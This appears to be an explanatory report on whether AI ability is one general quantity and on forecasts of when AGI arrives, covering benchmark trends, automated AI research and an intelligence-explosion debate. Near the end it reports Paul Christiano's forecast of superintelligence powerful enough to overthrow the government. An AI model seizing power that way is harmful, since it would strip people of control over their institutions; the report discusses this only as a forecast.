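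The correlations between test scores count somewhat against Kelly's argument, since a single factor accounts for much of the variation between models. Even without that evidence, an AI system that became better than people on every dimension would be better overall, however anyone weighted the dimensions. The argument therefore doesn't rule out AI surpassing people, but it does show that until a system is ahead on every dimension, there is no single answer to how close it is to human intelligence. Two rankings of GPT-6 Astra illustrate this. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch AI's index put it well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis's index gave the two models the same score.

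Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that people are not general either. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, is one of the authors. The paper argues that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that they seem general to themselves because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

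LeCun had said much the same in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, publicly told him he was wrong, with Elon Musk siding with Hassabis. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every possible environment. He argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything a computer can compute if given enough time, memory and data. He called brains "extremely general" and found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and play it as well as Carlsen does.

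Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and so can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. For example, an arbitrary rule that takes *n* yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes or a no needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits to store, one for each possible combination of inputs. With 52 inputs, that is about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored 32 bits, the brain would hold 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. That is too little to store most rules with 52 inputs, and each optic nerve has about a million fibres.

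But nearly all of those rules are noise, so this argument has the same weakness that Goldblum and colleagues found in the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite. Counting all possible rules doesn't show how much of the small, regular remainder a single system can learn, which is what matters for AI.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the word "general" than about the facts. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and LeCun said the dispute was largely about vocabulary. Both think that people can learn a very wide range of useful skills and that machines will be able to learn more.

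Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and to fill gaps where people have no skill. They recommend measuring it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure. They therefore reject the name "general intelligence" but, unlike Kelly, keep the idea of one quantity that developers can increase.

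Their claim that specialised systems will win is easier to test. They argue that a system with limited resources does better if it devotes them all to one task. This holds in chess, but so far not in mathematics, where general-purpose models produced the results of 2026. Training one large network on two tasks that share some structure can also improve its performance on both, as it did for speech and text in the experiments of Aghajanyan and colleagues. Specialisation therefore helps most where a task has little in common with others, or where a dedicated program that needs little computing power is already excellent.

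ARC Prize's organisers suspect that something general lies behind the recent results. Faisal reports that they see the same abilities (finding goals, planning, memory and exploration) in ARC-AGI-3 and in two mathematical results of 2026, OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This reading is plausible, but only a training experiment could show that practice on ARC-AGI-3 helps with mathematics, or the reverse.

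Whether AGI has already arrived depends even more on definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks people can do, or important tasks people can do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize tested the same model but did not claim that it was AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test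 for it.

### Many services and no single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, but he doesn't accept that a single system has to do it all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pointed out that customers want particular tasks done, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and that developers build systems to do them. AI research also consists of such tasks, including writing code, preparing data and running tests. Companies could automate these one by one until the collection of AI services could produce a new service for any new demand. The collection would then be generally capable without any single service being so.

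Drexler also separated learning from competence, much as Alexander separated the learner from the trained Go program. A developer can train a translation service in one place and run a fixed copy in another, and the copy doesn't need to be able to learn anything else.

The best reply is that a unified system may work better than separate services. Gwern argued in 2016 that AI systems that choose their own actions would outcompete those that only answer questions, because they can also choose what to look up, what to try and how to use their computation. Separate services also require somebody to divide each job into parts and pass the right information between them. When this goes wrong, much of what a good employee knows is lost.

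Developers have since built systems that mix general and specialised parts. When Claude designed proteins, it ran specialised models that did much of the skilled work, which is very close to what Drexler described. In Frieder's system for the ARC contest, several agents separately write and test programs for ARC-AGI-2, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers, but all of these agents run on one language model. Drexler expected separate systems for separate services, whereas in 2026 one set of weights often fills many roles, and developers add specialised tools where the general model is weak.

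His argument is therefore more accurate about how companies use AI than about how they train it. It also implies that AGI could arrive without any single system that people would call an AGI. Whether a collection of services counts as AGI again depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a collection could meet that standard if it needed little supervision. Someone who expects AGI to be one artificial mind could conclude that the same collection doesn't qualify.

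### Missing parts

A better learning algorithm does not automatically provide memory, the ability to keep learning, or the motivation and attention that puzzled Alexander most. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a later forum post, lists gaps in six areas, which are planning at several levels at once, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them.

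This argument accepts a scale of learning ability but denies that moving up it is enough to reach AGI. The reply is that some of the missing parts may appear by themselves when developers train systems on tasks that need them, and that engineers can add the rest. Alexander raised the first possibility, noting that DeepMind's game-playing agents could already switch between tasks and so had to have something like attention.

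Memory is the clearest case of a part that engineers added. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described running GPT-5.6 Sol with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. With these settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues went further, with software that had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.33% in the standard test to 95.35%, without changing its weights.

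These results confirm that a capable model can fail because it lacks a part unrelated to how well it learned, and that a forecaster who looked only at the learner would have missed this. But the missing part took only a few months to add, so a critic who lists missing parts also has to show that they are hard to supply.

Training has also partly closed another supposed gap, the lack of explicit symbolic models of the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need such models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, in which a line such as "retract10 to2" stood for a step in a plan. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added others for combat and for moving guards. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called these results extraordinarily vindicating. They support the view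 that symbolic models are useful, but weaken the case that designers have to build them in, because Astra's came from training. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Motives are harder to assess. Models now pursue a goal through games that take many hours, but developers still supply the goals through rewards and prompts. Whether this matters depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize's definition requires only the ability to acquire skills, and Drexler's services would need no aims of their own. Alexander's last step, an AI that acts in the world to pursue long-term goals, requires more, though a person could still supply those goals.

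Continual learning is the gap furthest from being closed. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files they can consult later, but their weights stay fixed. The same is true of the weights of the board-game players Ou describes. Notes are enough for a game, but a person who has done a job for ten years has also changed in ways that would be hard to write down. Nobody has shown that a model can match this with notes alone.

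An easy way to test this claim is to give a model and a new employee the same job on the same day and compare their progress over a year. If the model keeps pace by using notes and longer contexts, continual learning will have been an engineering problem, like memory in ARC-AGI-3. If it stops improving after a few weeks, developers will need a way to update its weights without overwriting what it has already learned, as Sutton has called for.

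## What each view predicts about when AGI arrives

On the single-line view, a forecaster needs one good measure of AI and a level on it that counts as AGI. The task-by-task view requires a date for every ability that AGI needs, and AGI arrives on the latest of those dates.

### Extending one line

A single-line forecast takes four steps. METR's time horizon is a convenient example.

1. Choose a scale. Here it is the 50% horizon for software tasks.
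2. Fit a trend. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.
3. Set a threshold. Suppose AGI has to manage tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours.
4. Read off the date. In May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes seven doublings, or 49 months, which gives mid-2030.

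Reasonable changes to the trend or the threshold move the predicted date by years. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
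| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |

The threshold is the hardest choice to justify, because nobody knows what length of software task would show that a model can also do a lawyer's job. The choice of scale matters too, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses several, including its own index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that even on a single scale, the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

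Rapid progress can also slow. In 2021 a reader of Astral Codex Ten compared AI with aircraft, which went from the Wright Flyer to jumbo jets in about sixty years but over the next sixty improved mainly in fuel efficiency, by 30%.

### Dating each ability

A task-by-task forecaster lists abilities and asks, for each one, how much training data exists, whether a computer can check the results, and how fast models have been improving at it. Such a forecaster might estimate when AI could replace a video editor, a job that Patel says GPT-6 can't do for him. The dates in this table are invented.

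| Ability | Training data | Can a computer check the result? | Supposed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the editing software | Plentiful, once developers build practice copies | Yes | 2028 |
| Choosing cuts that viewers will like | Many finished videos, few records of the choices behind them | Partly, from viewing figures | 2031 |
| Learning one client's tastes over several years | Very little | No | 2035 |

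The forecast for the job is 2035. If AI masters the software two years early, the forecast stays the same.

*Training AI will take longer than you think* (David Hugh-Jones, Wyclif's Dust, 2025) defends this way of thinking. Hugh-Jones believes neural networks can probably learn to do anything people do, but that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data for each task. Much of what a good worker knows is tacit knowledge that people learn through practice and seldom write down. He doubts that learning the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help a model much in becoming a good doctor, and asks whether learning town planning in Leeds would help it much with town planning in Bristol. He therefore expects "a slow grind" in which AI takes over one field after another, even if it can already reason as well as a person.

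The town planners are a weak example because a planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol doesn't have to retrain from scratch. The lawyer and the doctor are a better example because people take years to switch between those professions.

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, suggested guessing which abilities machines will acquire late by looking at how much people differ in them. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computation and software progress to get from club player to world champion. Such a wide range suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. People differ much less in how well they handle objects, so evolution probably did optimise that skill, and it should be harder for machines to match.

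Erdil said the same of agency and common sense, and saw no clear trend in them to extrapolate. One of his examples was Claude, which had taken about 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game. The following year, Claude Fable 5 finished a whole Pokémon game by itself, so progress on at least that part of the list was faster than he expected.

### Whether the abilities arrive together

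Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and a forecaster thinks each is 90% likely to exist by 2030. If the abilities arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If they arrive together because one general ability drives them all, the chance is 90%. Two forecasters can therefore give the same odds for every ability and still disagree widely about whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

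If the abilities are partly correlated, the chance of having all ten by 2030 falls in between. Suppose AI progress has an 80% chance of staying fast, which would make each ability 98% likely by 2030, and a 20% chance of slowing, which would make each 58% likely. Each ability is still 90% likely overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58), and the chance of having all ten is 65% (0.8 × 0.98<sup>10</sup> + 0.2 × 0.58<sup>10</sup>).

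The expected date of AGI also depends on how correlated the abilities' arrival dates are. If each of the ten dates is normally distributed with a median of 2030 and a standard deviation of five years, the median date for having all ten abilities is 2030 if they arrive together and about seven and a half years later if they arrive independently.

A forecaster needs to know whether a delay in one ability makes a delay in another more likely. The strong correlations between models' test scores seem to favour the higher figures, but they don't show this. Some correlation between delays is reasonable even on the task-by-task view, because every ability depends on the same chips and investors. A collapse in funding would delay all ten abilities, so 35% is probably too low even for someone who doubts that a general ability exists.

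Two abilities can also improve at the same rate and still reach human level years apart. METR's time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, computer use stays three to four years behind. A forecaster who dates AGI by when the leading ability reaches human level will be too early by at least that much, however strongly the two abilities are correlated.

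### How earlier forecasts turned out

Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2021, a startup worker ranked problems by messiness, from games through text and image generation to a programmer's daily work. This person guessed that AGI was centuries away.

The predicted order was roughly right, but the pace was badly wrong. At the time, the worker thought generated text and pictures were obviously worse than even mediocre human work. Image generators became popular the next year, and by 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the programmer's job. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI has not reached the top of the scale, since no model met the standard for an employee on any task in Epoch AI's tests.

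The worker was sceptical about AGI but still put all of AI on one scale. The comment includes no calculation, but assuming a steady pace gives the same answer. AI research was about 65 years old in 2021, and the worker put recognition tasks, which computers then did well but imperfectly, at 20–30% of the way to AGI. At that pace, the rest would take another 150 to 260 years. Progress then sped up so much that this pace was no use for predicting when AGI would arrive.

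Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a purer single-line forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. He expected both factors to grow about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined, and thought this growth would produce AI that could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), whose author had substantial help from Claude, finds that effective compute grew roughly as he predicted and that investment grew faster. He was wrong that open models would fall far behind. The scorecard leaves open whether his AGI forecast will prove correct.

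Aschenbrenner's forecast has been much more accurate about pace than the 2021 comment when judged by the same standard, but it has been tested over a shorter period and mainly on inputs. The scorecard also rates his prediction that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work as on track, citing high benchmark scores. Epoch AI's hand-graded results suggest that this rating is generous. A smooth trend in computation does not show what models can do at each point in the trend.

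Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a longer forecast within weeks of the 2021 comment. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like* described each coming year. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. It judged seven of the nine predictions for 2022 completely correct, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024.

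Since then, most forecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026.

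Even people who extrapolated from past trends were often too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a forecast from the start of 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. By May, the horizon had reached at least 16 hours.

A few forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI automating AI research within two years. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

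This record favours people who expected fast progress, but it mostly covers benchmarks and revenue. Todd notes that forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The task-by-task view predicts this combination of very fast progress on well-defined tasks and little change in most jobs.

### Automated AI research as a way round the gaps

A list of missing abilities matters less if people don't have to supply them all. AI might master AI research early, and automated researchers could then work on the rest. Suppose AI research is 90% likely to be automated by 2030, and automated researchers would then have an 80% chance of soon supplying the other nine abilities. The chance of getting all ten this way is 72%, about twice the chance for ten independent abilities.

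This argument changed Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI that matches the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

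Patel concedes that AI has been better at proving results and finding counterexamples than at inventing new theories, a limitation the philosopher Toby Ord has stressed. He argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so group theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, and they can find that out without a theory by having a system try thousands of changes.

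He also thinks much of AI research consists of combining known ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since they had already identified attention, its central mechanism. A system that can draw on the whole literature and work without tiring might find many such combinations.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check most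 of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that more computation and better methods each contributed half of earlier progress. For the pace of progress to double while computation grows as before, better methods must contribute three times as much as they did. Researchers also need computers for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model the rate of new methods rises only with the square root of their labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as research advances. Anthropic's staff informally report about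 twelve.

The same arithmetic shows how computation could hold back further acceleration. To quadruple the original pace, methods would have to contribute seven times as much as before, which takes 49 times the labour. AI might supply that labour, but the amount needed grows much faster than the pace of progress.

### The dispute about the feedback loop

Whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If every doubling takes a year, ten doublings take ten years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before because good ideas are running out, ten doublings take about 26 years.

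Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the world (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this speedup would continue for long. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates research.

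On 24 November, Patel replied to a reader who uses AI at work every day and had not seen the progress his essay described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. But he said GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3, and he expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models.

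Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that AI research is harder to check than Patel assumes, because someone has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't exploit and collect data for it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as the loss on text a model has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements to learning algorithms made for one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

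There is strong evidence that learning procedures are general, but Patel's measures are less convincing. Loss can fall without a matching gain in the skills people want, and success at new games is weak evidence that a system can edit a video.

Wu's point about data is harder to answer, especially for Patel, who had argued in June that models needed hundreds of experts to teach them each new skill. He now points out that data for pre-training, the broad first phase of training, improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning. That answers Wu's point for pre-training, but not for tacit skills that nobody has recorded. Automated researchers could get around the lack of recorded examples only by finding a learning algorithm that needs much less data, as Kokotajlo expects them to.

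In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) considers it reasonable to expect AI to automate pre-training research on the current kind of model within two or three years. He expects this to make models far cheaper and experiments far easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". AI could then greatly speed up AI research while its own abilities remain uneven.

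### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest forecasts come from people who extend recent trends to the automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set their threshold at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They tried several trends:

| What they extended | Date for the threshold |
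|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is limited evidence because several of these methods use figures from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasters. The report surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%. Forecasts that depend on the slope of a recent trend change quickly when the slope changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

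Forecasts that put AGI later usually use a broader milestone. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with very good records at predicting events.

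| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion beyond any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
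| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century |
| Panel's experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an even more urgent forecast from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Unless developers slow down, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

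The panel's dates fit the task-by-task view. Its definition requires AI to succeed in every occupation, so it isn't met until AI succeeds in the slowest one. If there were 100 occupations, each independently 99% likely to meet the standard by some date, the chance that all of them would is only 37%. The experts were also very uncertain. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, they put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039 and a 25% chance on it happening after 2065. Overall, they gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

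The panel also expected the trend in time horizons to slow. When the survey began in April, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would give. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, but the same trend would get there in the autumn of 2027. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The panel therefore probably underestimated the pace of progress in software, but this is weaker evidence about whether its dates for the slowest occupations are too late.

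Erdil's dates have also moved earlier. In 2023 he expected AI that could do any remote job in about 40 years, and in 2025 he expected it in about 30. His median date for full automation, which is at least as demanding, is 2040, much sooner than either estimate implied. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If AI can fold laundry by the end of 2027 but still can't do most office jobs, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the speed of the feedback loop, and the date of AGI will depend more on the slowest abilities on the list.
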